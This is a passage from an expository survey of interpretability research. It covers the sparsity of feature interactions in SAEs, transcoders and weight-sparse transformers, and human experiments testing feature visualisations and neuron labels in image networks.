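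The number of interactions counted depends on what replaces a cut edge. *Circuit Condensation* selects circuits by giving each cut edge its value from another prompt. When it used averages instead, the accuracy of circuits for one task dropped to 0.00 in two of its models, while the circuit in a third model still scored 0.92. Its results suggest that the choice matters more as more edges are cut, which is a concern for tests that remove 90% of them. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) also found that a well-known circuit's score changed with the replacement values, and with whether the experimenter removed edges or whole components.

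Comparing bases under identical conditions avoids some of these problems, but it needs good baselines. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of edges, and every circuit beat all of its random sets. The equivalent baseline for a basis would be a random rotation of the layer, which would show how many edges an arbitrary basis needs. Bushnaq and colleagues used only PCA as a baseline, so their results show that LIB is often somewhat sparser than PCA, but not how either compares with an arbitrary basis.

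### Why the language-model graphs stayed dense

Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the dense graphs, like the unclear features, come from LIB's assumption that a layer has no more features than dimensions. That assumption is wrong for language models if they represent features in superposition.

The pentagon from the toy networks, with five features in two dimensions, shows why this would lead to dense interactions. Any basis for that layer has two directions, and each can be at right angles to at most one of the five features. Each basis direction therefore responds to at least four features, however the basis is rotated. Even if every feature affected only one feature in the next layer, each basis direction would appear to affect at least four.

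This explanation fits the results, since LIB did better on small networks with few things to represent, but the experiments don't test it. The graphs might also be dense because 500 passages were too few to compute the basis for GPT-2, because the ranking was poor, or because language models really have dense interactions.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq and colleagues dropped the assumption and moved from activations to weights. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one direction. For the two-by-two matrix above, the singular directions give such a sum,

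$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \frac{3}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

but the newer method can use more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, so it can accommodate superposition. As in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, only a few parts should be necessary on any one input. Removing any combination of the others should leave the output nearly unchanged, even when an adversary picks the combination to do as much damage as possible. The team applied this method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, about half the size of GPT-2 small.

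## Sparse interactions in learned dictionaries and sparse networks

Standard SAE training limits how many features are active at once, but not how many other features each one depends on. The interactions between SAE features therefore aren't necessarily much sparser than those in the LIB graphs, even though an SAE, like the newer weight-based method, can have more features than the layer has dimensions.

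### One input or many

Suppose two adjacent layers each have a dictionary of 10,000 features, with 32 in each active on any one input. Each input then has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs of active features, one from each layer. Sparse activation keeps this number small, but all 1,024 pairs may interact, in which case each active feature in the second layer depends on every active feature in the first.

A feature can depend on far more features across a dataset than it does for any single input, because different features are active on different inputs. Suppose a second-layer feature for animals depends on only one active feature per input, such as "dog" on one and "heron" on another. Its interactions are as sparse as possible on every input, yet it may depend on hundreds of features across the dataset. The phrase "any animal" summarizes these, but a feature that depended on hundreds of unrelated features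 would have no such summary.

Interactions can be sparse on each input but dense over a dataset. Explaining why a model gave a particular answer requires the interactions on that one input, while explaining what a feature does in general requires the interactions over a dataset.

### Jacobian sparse autoencoders

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries to have sparse interactions on each input. They train a pair of SAEs, one on the input of an MLP layer and one on its output. Each SAE keeps only the $k$ largest feature activations on a token and sets the rest to zero. Write $h$ and $y$ for the layer's input and output, $\hat h$ and $\hat y$ for their reconstructions, and $f$ and $g$ for the feature activations in the two dictionaries. The training loss is

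$$L = \text{MSE}(h, \hat h) + \text{MSE}(y, \hat y) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}|J_{ij}|, \qquad J_{ij} = \frac{\partial g_i}{\partial f_j},$$

where MSE is the mean squared error. The last term penalises the average size of the derivatives between active features, and $\lambda$ sets how much this counts. With $\lambda = 0$, the method trains two ordinary SAEs.

With 32,000 features in each dictionary, the full Jacobian has about a billion entries per token, or a trillion for a batch of 1,000 tokens. But the penalty only needs the pairs in which both features are active, which leaves 1,024 entries per token when $k = 32$. Farnik and colleagues compute these entries directly:

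$$J_{\text{active}} = W_{\text{enc}}W_2 \cdot \text{diag}(\phi'(z)) \cdot W_1 W_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the MLP layer's weights, and $\phi'(z)$ is the slope of each neuron's activation function on the current token. $W_{\text{dec}}$ contains only the directions of the active input features, and $W_{\text{enc}}$ contains only the encoder rows of the active output features. On a small model, training a pair with the penalty took 72 minutes and training one ordinary SAE took 33, so the penalty adds little to the time needed to train two SAEs.

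In Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters, the penalty greatly reduced the number of derivatives above small thresholds such as 0.01. This number can fall without any gain in sparsity. For example, halving derivatives of 0.4, 0.016, 0.016 and 0.016 lowers the number above 0.01 from four to one without changing their relative sizes. Farnik and colleagues therefore compared several norms of the Jacobian, some of which depend mostly on its largest entries. If the penalty only shrank the derivatives, all the norms would fall at about the same rate. They found that the derivatives shrank slightly, but most of the effect was a real gain in sparsity.

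The gain comes with some loss of accuracy. With $\lambda$ around 0.5 in the largest model, replacing activations with reconstructions harmed the model's predictions only slightly more than it did with ordinary SAEs. In the smaller models, every measure of quality got worse once $\lambda$ was above 1, and almost all of the damage was in the output dictionary. Fuzzing scores were about the same as for ordinary SAEs, though the problems with those scores described earlier make this weak evidence that the features are equally easy to explain.

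Because derivatives describe only small changes, Farnik and colleagues also tested a large one by subtracting 1 from features whose median activation was 2.5. In the smallest model, the derivative correctly predicted the change in the output feature for 97.5% of 10,000 pairs. For another 2.1%, the derivative was near zero but the change was large, typically because the subtraction switched the output feature off. This test changes one feature at a time, so it can miss redundant features like the two French detectors. The penalty covers only pairs in which both features are active, so it ignores cases where one feature keeps another off.

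Interaction sparsity seems to distinguish trained networks from random ones better than explanation scores do. With ordinary SAEs, the Jacobian was somewhat sparser for a trained model than for a copy with random weights, and adding the penalty made the gap much wider. This is promising, but the comparison again counts derivatives above fixed thresholds, so part of the gap may come from a difference in the derivatives' overall size.

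These results concern sparsity on single inputs, and the graph for a whole dataset is much larger. In a sample of text that Farnik and colleagues ran through the 410-million-parameter model, feature pairs that were active together at least once were active together on an average of 119 tokens, and half of these pairs on six or fewer. Each token has 1,024 active pairs, so the sample must contain about nine times as many distinct pairs as tokens.

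Most of these interactions are very weak. The median pair had an average derivative of about 0.0007, while one of the strongest pairs reached 0.4. Both features in that strong pair are active on the part of a negative contraction before "'t", such as "didn" in "didn't". The pair is easy to interpret, but the layer may only be passing on a property its input already contained.

### Circuits with error nodes

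Jacobian SAEs cover one MLP layer at a time. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) had already connected SAE features across a whole model, Pythia-70M, for one task at a time. SAEs don't reconstruct activations perfectly, so the paper writes each activation vector as $h = \hat h + \varepsilon$, where $\hat h$ is the SAE's reconstruction, and gives the error $\varepsilon$ its own node in the graph. These errors accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance.

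One of their tasks is to choose the right verb form after prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". They measure a node's effect by replacing its activation on one prompt with its activation on the other, an interchange intervention, and recording the change in the margin between "is" and "are". Doing this for every node would take too long, so they estimate the effects with integrated gradients. They keep the nodes with large effects and select edges in a similar way.

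To score the resulting circuit $C$, they replace every node outside it with its average and compute

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)},$$

where $m$ is the average margin, $M$ is the full model and $\emptyset$ is the model with every node averaged. If these margins are 2 for the circuit, 3 for the full model and 0.5 with everything averaged, the score is $1.5/2.5 = 0.6$. Marks and colleagues call this ratio faithfulness, which is a narrower sense than the one used so far. They also compute it for all the nodes *outside* the circuit. That score should be near zero, since a high value would mean the circuit has left out nodes that can do the task without it.

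Fewer than 100 feature nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Removing a few feature nodes eliminated the performance, whereas hundreds of neurons had to be removed for the same effect. Circuits were scored only from layer 2 onwards, because earlier features often respond to specific words that may not appear in the test sentences.

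Marks and colleagues warn that the comparison with neurons isn't quite fair, because each error node stands for a vector of 512 numbers that nobody has interpreted. When they removed the errors in the residual stream, performance dropped sharply. Some of the computation that the small circuits seem to explain therefore passes through parts of the activations that the dictionaries fail to capture. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that circuits can be sparse with neurons as their nodes.

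A small circuit may also explain only a small part of the behaviour. Marks and colleagues wanted a circuit with few enough nodes to label by hand, so they used a strict threshold for sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb must agree with "athlete". The circuit had 86 nodes and scored only 0.21.

### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build a graph for a single prompt. The graph's nodes come from a transcoder, a network that learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input using sparsely active features. In their cross-layer version, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later MLPs.

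Attribution graphs are computed with the model's attention patterns and rescaling factors fixed at their values on the prompt. This makes the effect of one feature on another's input linear, so the strength of the edge between them is the first feature's activation times a weight. Error nodes add the difference between the real MLP outputs and the transcoder's. With these corrections, the graph's output always matches the model's exactly, so the match isn't evidence that the graph is right. Without them, replacing the MLPs with the largest transcoder for an 18-layer model preserved the most likely next token on only half of the test prompts.

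Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. To compute them, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node to sum to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, the influence along paths of every length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

The **replacement score** is the share of the influence on the output that starts from the prompt's words rather than from error nodes. The **completeness score** is the share of nodes' inputs that don't come directly from error nodes, weighting each node by its influence on the output.

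Suppose the output gets 0.8 of its input from a feature and 0.2 from an error node, and the feature gets 0.75 of its input from a word and 0.25 from another error node. The replacement score is $0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.6$. The completeness score averages the non-error shares of input, 0.8 and 0.75, with weight 1 for the output and 0.8 for the feature, which gives $(1 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.75)/1.8 \approx 0.78$. The replacement score is lower because it excludes the part of the feature's influence that comes from an error node.

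On one prompt, a graph with cross-layer features had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. Path length could explain most of the difference in replacement scores. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with cross-layer features and 3.7 with separate transcoders. If each step keeps 80% of the influence with cross-layer features and 78% with separate transcoders, the remaining shares are $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$, close to the measured replacement scores.

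Shorter paths are easier to read, but they may not match the model. On a prompt about capital cities, separate transcoders gave a path of seven features that all represented Copenhagen, while the cross-layer graph contained only first-layer features. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the model strengthens this signal in stages, the cross-layer graph is unfaithful to the model.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so pruning removes the nodes and edges with the least influence. The removed nodes then count as errors in the scores. The table shows this trade-off between graph size and scores for a prompt in which the model completes an acronym.

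| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

A high score shows that features account for most of the graph, but not that the model computes its answer this way. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues ablated features in the model itself. The graph's estimates of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. When they made the same changes to the model and to its linear replacement, the effects one layer later were similar in direction (cosine similarity about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The graphs also don't show why the model attends to one word rather than another, because the method holds attention fixed.

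Extending the graphs from one prompt to a dataset is harder. The direct weight $V_{st}$ between features $s$ and $t$ is the same on every prompt, so it may seem a natural measure of their general interaction. But with millions of features sharing the residual stream, many pairs have large weights even though they are never active together. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the strongest weights led to features with no clear relation to games. Ameisen and colleagues correct for this by using the features' activations $a_s$ and $a_t$:

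$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. A weight of 5 between features that are never active together becomes 0. If the weight is only 0.1 but $s$ has activation 4 whenever $t$ is active, the result is 0.4.

Many more of the games feature's strongest connections made sense after this correction. However, some extremely small weights became strong connections, so the corrected graph may largely reflect which features tend to be active together. The raw weights worked better on a narrow set of prompts. Among features active on two-digit additions, most connections were interpretable without correction.

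### Networks with few weights

All these graphs depend on a dictionary that researchers train after the model, so the graphs' structure may partly come from the dictionary. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) avoided this by training models with few connections. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains. The nodes are individual neurons and channels, so the graph needs no error nodes.

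They trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 tasks with two possible continuations each, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of nodes that reaches a loss of 0.15, or a geometric mean probability of about 0.86 for the right answer, when every other node is fixed at its average value over the training data. The size of the circuit is the number of nonzero weights between the selected nodes, and the overall measure is the geometric mean of these sizes over the tasks.

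Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with similar training loss. The comparison is good in that it uses absolute counts and the same loss on each task. But the procedure removes nodes, not individual edges. In a dense model, nearly every weight between the remaining nodes is nonzero, so it counts as an edge even if the task doesn't need it. Removing edges individually might reduce the difference.

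The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and uses 9 of the 41 edges that its neurons and attention channels have in total. One neuron is active on both single and double opening quotation marks, and another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching mark.

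Another circuit decides whether a list needs one or two closing brackets. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list too early. The complete model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence than a small edge count, because the explanation predicted behaviour on inputs that the researchers hadn't used to find the circuit. But the circuit's six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task.

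If the total number of parameters is fixed, making the weights sparser shrinks the circuits but also makes the model worse at predicting code. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts code better. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues haven't been able to scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

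The evidence that the results carry over to dense models is only preliminary. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, which made the dense model much more likely to predict a single mark after a double one. A similar test on a second task had a weaker effect. The experiments show that a channel in the sparse model can help find a direction that steers the dense model, but the dense model's interactions along that direction may still be dense.

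*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, but that this isn't true of dense models, including Pythia-70M. The method might still apply to dense models given a better way to divide up their weights, which the parameter decomposition described in the previous section aims to find.

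### Comparing graphs of different sizes

Papers often report sparsity as the share of edges that a network does not need. This works for comparing two bases with the same number of features, but not a small basis with a large dictionary. The table gives an invented example.

| | Two layers of 100 features | Two layers of 10,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Possible edges | 10,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Share of edges needed | 20% | 0.1% |
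| Edges needed | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| Average number of edges into each second-layer feature | 20 | 10 |

The large dictionary needs 50 times as many edges as the small basis, even though it is 200 times sparser when measured by the share of possible edges it uses. That share is so low because the number of possible edges grows with the square of the number of features. The small basis would leave less to read for someone who wants to understand the whole graph, but the large dictionary might be better for explaining a single feature, since its average feature has half as many inputs.

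None of these numbers measures how many edges matter on one input. If 32 of the 10,000 features are active in each layer, the count could be anything from 0 to 1,024, depending on whether the needed edges connect features that tend to be active together, so it has to be measured. The percentages for Jacobian SAEs don't give the count by themselves either, because they are shares of the $k^2$ active pairs. Ten percent is about 102 pairs when $k = 32$ and about 410 when $k = 64$.

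A useful comparison would report:

- the number of edges needed at several levels of performance, with the same levels for both bases
- the number of features in use in each layer
- the number of edges per feature, including for the most connected features
- the number of edges that matter on a typical input
- the loss when the features replace the original activations, or the share of influence that comes from error nodes.

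The level of performance matters because part of the output may be much easier to reproduce than the rest. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) estimated which subgraph of a given size best reproduces a language model's full output. A small subgraph, mostly in the early layers, could reproduce the top of the model's next-token distribution.

A dictionary can have few edges because it leaves out part of the computation. If error nodes supply that part, the graph will look simple while the model still performs well. Reporting the loss or the error share also guards against this problem.

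## What people can predict from pictures of a unit's preferences

Even a graph with very few edges is of little use to someone who can't tell what its features respond to. For image networks, the explanation of a feature is often a set of pictures. Since 2020, several teams have tested such explanations by asking participants to use the pictures to predict how the unit responds to new images, then counting how many predictions are correct. They adapted this task from psychophysics, the experimental study of perception, because asking people whether the pictures make sense would only measure plausibility.

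### The forced-choice task

Each trial concerns one unit. In the usual version, the participant sees nine reference images on the right of the screen that activate the unit strongly, and nine on the left that activate it weakly. Between them are two new images, called queries, and the participant has to pick the one that activates the unit more. The unit is usually a channel of a convolutional network. A channel applies the same small detector at every position in an image, and its activation is the detector's average output over all positions.

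Accuracy is the share of correct choices, and someone who always guesses will be right 50% of the time. If a participant knows the answer on a share $s$ of the trials and guesses on the rest, then

$$\text{accuracy} = s + \frac{1-s}{2}.$$

An accuracy of 80% would therefore mean that the participant knew the answer on 60% of the trials.

A participant can score high with the wrong idea of what a unit responds to. If participants pick the query image that better fits their idea, their accuracy is the chance that a strongly activating image fits the idea better than a weakly activating one. This is the AUC of the idea, one of the scores that failed the extra-labels test. For example, a unit may be active only on dogs' snouts while the participant thinks it responds to animals. If one in ten of the weakly activating queries shows an animal, the participant has to guess on 10% of the trials and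 gets the rest right, for an accuracy of 95%.

### Synthetic images and photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, used this task to measure how much feature visualisations help people. They chose Inception V1 (GoogLeNet), an older image classifier that most work on feature visualisation had studied. The references were either synthetic images or photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and a control condition had no references. The queries were always photographs.

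In the first experiment, ten participants were 92% accurate with photographs, 82% accurate with synthetic references, and close to chance without references. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs only as a baseline. Participants were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster.

A second experiment with 23 participants gave the same overall result. People who knew about convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't. When participants saw only one reference image instead of nine, accuracy fell to 65% with a synthetic image and 73% with a photograph. Borowski and colleagues also compared units that researchers had picked because they looked easy to interpret with units picked at random. Participants were slightly more accurate on the hand-picked units, but the difference was not statistically significant.

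These figures are close to the best people could do with such pictures, because Borowski and colleagues deliberately chose queries from the most extreme activations. The design may also favour photographs. If a unit is active on dogs' snouts, most of the reference photographs will show whole dogs, and so will the correct query. A participant can then match dogs with dogs without noticing the snouts.

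### Covering part of an image

Supporters of feature visualisation argue that synthetic images can help when features usually appear together. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, so photographs can't show which of the two a unit responds to. A synthetic image might contain only the part that activates the unit.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this argument with a harder task. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch hiding part of the image. They placed one patch where it kept the activation as high as possible and the other where it made the activation as low as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that activates the unit more. For the snout unit, this means noticing that one patch covers the snout and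 the other covers, say, some grass.

The team recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and collected 50 sets of answers in each of five conditions. The references in the first four conditions were synthetic images, photographs, a mixture of both, and photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch. The fifth condition had no references.

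Accuracy was 68% with synthetic images, 66% to 67% with the other kinds of pictures, and 60% without reference pictures. Two of the researchers answered every trial themselves and also did about equally well with every kind of picture. So the experiment gives no sign that synthetic images are better than photographs at isolating what activates a unit.

People can beat chance without references because some patches are more likely to matter whatever the unit is. Covering the main object usually changes a unit's response more than covering a piece of sky. Zimmermann and colleagues listed several such strategies, including choosing the copy whose patch is further from the centre. The 68% should therefore be compared with 60% rather than 50%, just as an automated score should be compared with the score of the best rule that ignores the explanation.

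The task intervenes on the image, not the unit. It tests whether people know which part of an image activates the unit, a more demanding version of an input claim. It doesn't test what the unit does to later layers.

### Larger networks

If superposition makes neurons hard to interpret, larger networks might be easier to understand, because they have more neurons to represent separate features. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this idea on nine networks, ranging in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to a version of ConvNeXt with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

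They returned to the original task, with nine reference images on each side, and chose 84 units at random from each network. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers, with 30 people answering for each unit. A single unit's score is still imprecise, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points if its true accuracy is 80%. The average over a network is more precise because it uses about 2,500 answers.

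With photographs as references, people were about 80% accurate for every network. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs were slightly harder. Synthetic images helped less than photographs in every network. Earlier researchers had expected clearer synthetic images from networks trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to their input. People were indeed much more accurate with synthetic images from one such network than with those from its ordinary version, but photographs still worked much better.

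The 80% applies only to queries with extreme activations. When Zimmermann and colleagues used less extreme ones, scores dropped sharply. A participant who can tell the images with the strongest activations from those with the weakest may therefore know little about how the unit responds to most images.

### Synthetic images that show something else

An accuracy of 82% shows that synthetic images usually contain some information about a unit, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular image does. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built networks in which the synthetic images have nothing to do with how units respond to photographs.

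Their first method adds a few units to a finished network. Let $F$ be the activation of a unit that responds to feathers and $D$ that of one that responds to donuts. A small classifier gives $E = 1$ if the input is a photograph and $E = 0$ if it is a synthetic image. With a large constant $k$, the new unit computes

$$A = \text{ReLU}(D - kE) + \text{ReLU}\big(F - k(1-E)\big).$$

Suppose $k = 100$, $D = 3$ and $F = 5$. On a photograph, the first term is $\text{ReLU}(3 - 100) = 0$ and the second is $\text{ReLU}(5) = 5$, so the new unit responds like the feather unit. On a synthetic image, the first term is 3 and the second is 0, so it responds like the donut unit. Feature visualisation starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise the activation. The classifier classifies the image as synthetic at every step, so only changes that raise $D$ raise the activation, and the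 result is a picture of a donut.

Geirhos and colleagues did this for every unit in the last layer of Inception V1, and could make the units' pictures show any image they chose, including the Mona Lisa. The network's ImageNet accuracy fell only slightly, from 69.1% to 68.7%.

The second method needs no classifier. Synthetic images activate units much more strongly than photographs do, so one can add a unit with a threshold that no photograph reaches. The added unit stays at zero on photographs but determines the picture that visualisation produces. In one layer of ResNet-50, this gave all 512 units nearly identical pictures without changing the network's accuracy.

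Both methods require someone to tamper with the network, which Geirhos and colleagues say may rarely be plausible, so they looked for a similar problem in ordinary networks. If a last-layer unit responds to cats, a good synthetic image for it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do, such as units for paws. To judge the similarity, they measured how similar the activations are for two photographs of the same class, which is the most one could hope for, and for two photographs of different classes. They found that the network processes synthetic images along largely different paths from photographs.

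This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the pictures misrepresent what activates the unit. A synthetic image of fur and a photograph of a cat could activate the cat unit through different paths in the network, and someone who saw the fur would still choose the right query.

Geirhos and colleagues call feature visualisation a useful tool, and they cite the experiments with participants as evidence that synthetic images appear to provide some information, although people often struggle to make sense of them. Their objection concerns reliability. They define a visualisation method as unreliable if two units can have the same picture but behave differently on relevant images. One such pair is enough, so a method can be unreliable even if people's average accuracy with its pictures is far above chance. They also prove that visualisation can only be guaranteed to be reliable if one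 already knows a lot about the network. An experiment with participants can't provide that guarantee, because it measures how informative the pictures are for a sample of units in one network.

### Neurons and dictionary features

All the experiments above used individual neurons or channels. If these are polysemantic, participants may fail because the unit is a bad choice rather than because the pictures are bad. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024; final version 2026) compared neurons with dictionary features on the same task.

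They got their dictionaries from non-negative matrix factorisation instead of an SAE. Let each row of a matrix $H$ contain a layer's activations on one image. The method looks for two smaller matrices with no negative entries such that

$$H \approx Z D^\top.$$

Each column of $D$ is a direction, and each row of $Z$ gives the strength of each direction in one image. Suppose a layer has three neurons and the directions are $(1,1,0)$ for dogs and $(0,1,1)$ for cars. A dog might produce the activations $(2,2,0)$ and a car $(0,3,3)$. The middle neuron is active on both images, but each direction is present in only one. Colin and colleagues preferred this method because an SAE can learn directions with negative entries, and activations after a ReLU can't point in those directions because they are never negative.

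For each of 80 neurons in ResNet-50, the researchers took the 300 images that activated it most and learned ten directions from the whole layer's activations on those images. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest of the ten. One group of participants saw trials for the neurons, and another saw trials for the matching directions.

The first experiment followed the usual design and exposed a flaw in it. If all the images on the left show monkeys, a participant can rule out a query that shows a monkey without knowing what the images on the right have in common. For the second experiment, Colin and colleagues therefore used weakly activating images on the left from the same categories as those on the right, or from related categories if there weren't enough. The third experiment applied this control to VGG16, an older network. The three experiments included 392 participants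 who passed the attention checks.

| Network | Left-hand images | Accuracy with neurons | Accuracy with dictionary features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Any category | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | Matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The differences between neurons and dictionary features are all statistically significant. In ResNet-50, the difference grew from about 5 percentage points to about 9 once the categories matched, so the flaw in the first design doesn't explain it. If we correct the controlled ResNet-50 results for guessing, participants knew the answer on 52% of the trials with neurons and 70% with dictionary features. Colin and colleagues looked through the trials and concluded that their control had only partly fixed the flaw.

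The way Colin and colleagues chose the directions limits how far the result applies to dictionaries in general. Each direction captures the most common pattern among one neuron's top images, so we should expect the direction's top images to be less mixed than the neuron's. The experiment confirms that people notice the difference. It doesn't test the other nine directions, or a dictionary trained on a whole layer's activations over a broad set of images, which is how researchers normally use SAEs. Colin and colleagues leave the test of such a dictionary to future work.

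They also report that the advantage of dictionary features grows in deeper layers. For dictionary features, the correlation between accuracy and depth was 0.35 in ResNet-50 and 0.38 in VGG16. For neurons, it was 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests. With only 80 units per network, however, the gap between 0.38 and 0.24 in VGG16 could easily be due to chance.

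The choice of units changed the comparison between the two networks. With neurons, ResNet-50 and VGG16 were about equally easy to interpret. With dictionary features, ResNet-50 did significantly better, at 85.1% against 81.5%. Colin and colleagues explain this by measuring how close each direction $d$ in a layer of $p$ neurons is to a single neuron:

$$\frac{\sqrt p - \|d\|_1 / \|d\|_2}{\sqrt p - 1}.$$

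Here $\|d\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries and $\|d\|_2$ is the length of the vector. The score is 1 if the direction is a single neuron and 0 if it is spread evenly over all neurons. With four neurons, $(1,1,0,0)$ gives $(2 - 1.41)/(2-1) \approx 0.59$. The average was 0.40 in ResNet-50 and 0.45 in VGG16, so features in ResNet-50 are spread over somewhat more neurons. Judging ResNet-50 by its neurons therefore puts it at a disadvantage.

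Colin and colleagues take the lower score as a sign of greater superposition, but features that don't align with individual neurons would lower it even without superposition. A ranking of networks based on neurons can mislead in either case, so the practical advice is the same.

### Asking a crowd about the whole range of activations

The forced-choice task needs no written label. When an explanation has a label, researchers often ask online workers whether it fits the neuron's top images, which measures only recall. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses workers to help measure the correlation between a neuron's activations and its label over a whole dataset. Workers see a label and 15 images at a time and select the images that the label fits, rather than predicting activations. Their selections supply the concept vector.

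Labelling everything this way would be expensive. At \$0.06 for 15 images, one answer about one image costs \$0.004, so three answers for each of 50,000 images cost \$600, which covers only one label for one neuron. Workers were also wrong about 23% of the time on these tasks.

To reduce the number of images, the team chose them by importance sampling. Let $\bar a$ and $\bar c$ be an image's activation and label value after subtracting the average over the dataset and dividing by the standard deviation. The correlation is the average of $\bar a \bar c$ over all images. The best way to estimate it from a few images is to draw each one with a probability proportional to the size of its contribution:

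$$q^*(x) \propto |\bar a\,\bar c|.$$

For example, suppose four images have the products 1.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 0, which average 0.5. We draw them with probabilities 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, and correct for the uneven sampling by dividing each product by four times its image's probability. The first image gives $1.6/3.2 = 0.5$, and the second and third each give $0.2/0.4 = 0.5$. Any single draw therefore gives the right average, whereas a single uniform draw would give 0, 0.2 or 1.6.

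Nobody knows $\bar c$ before the workers have answered, so the team used estimates from SigLIP, a model that rates how well a text fits an image. They drew images from the resulting probabilities 80% of the time and uniformly the other 20%. Every image can therefore turn up, and none gets more than five times the weight it would have in a uniform sample. This method needed about one thirteenth as many images for the same precision. The gain depends on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. The sampling cut the error to about a seventh for neurons where SigLIP was nearly perfect, but made almost no difference where SigLIP was close to guessing.

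To handle mistakes, they calculated the probability that a label fits an image given all the answers about it. Suppose that labels fit 5% of images and that each worker is wrong 23% of the time. If two of three workers say yes, the probability is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.77^2 \times 0.23}{0.05 \times 0.77^2 \times 0.23 + 0.95 \times 0.23^2 \times 0.77} \approx 0.15.$$

A majority vote would have counted this image as a yes. If all three say yes, the probability is about 0.66. The team also tried a version that starts from SigLIP's estimate for each image instead of 5%, which mixes human and machine judgement.

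The main study covered 100 neurons in a late layer of ResNet-50 and 100 in ViT-B-16, a vision transformer. Five methods labeled each neuron, giving 1,000 pairs of neuron and label. For each pair, three workers judged each of 180 images, which cost \$2.16 per pair and \$2,160 in total. The team estimates that uniform sampling and majority votes would have cost about \$90,000 for the same precision. In a trial run with known answers, a study of this size had an expected error of roughly 20% to 25% for a single correlation, so the averages over many neurons are more trustworthy than the score of any one label.

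The table shows the average correlation over both networks. CLIP-Dissect appeared earlier. MAIA and DnD use large language models to write their labels, while Linear Explanations chooses labels from a fixed list to fit the neuron's whole range of activations. INVERT is another of the simpler methods.

| Labelling method | Human answers only | Human answers combined with SigLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.114 | 0.213 |
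| CLIP-Dissect | 0.098 | 0.146 |
| INVERT | 0.081 | 0.132 |
| DnD | 0.085 | 0.104 |
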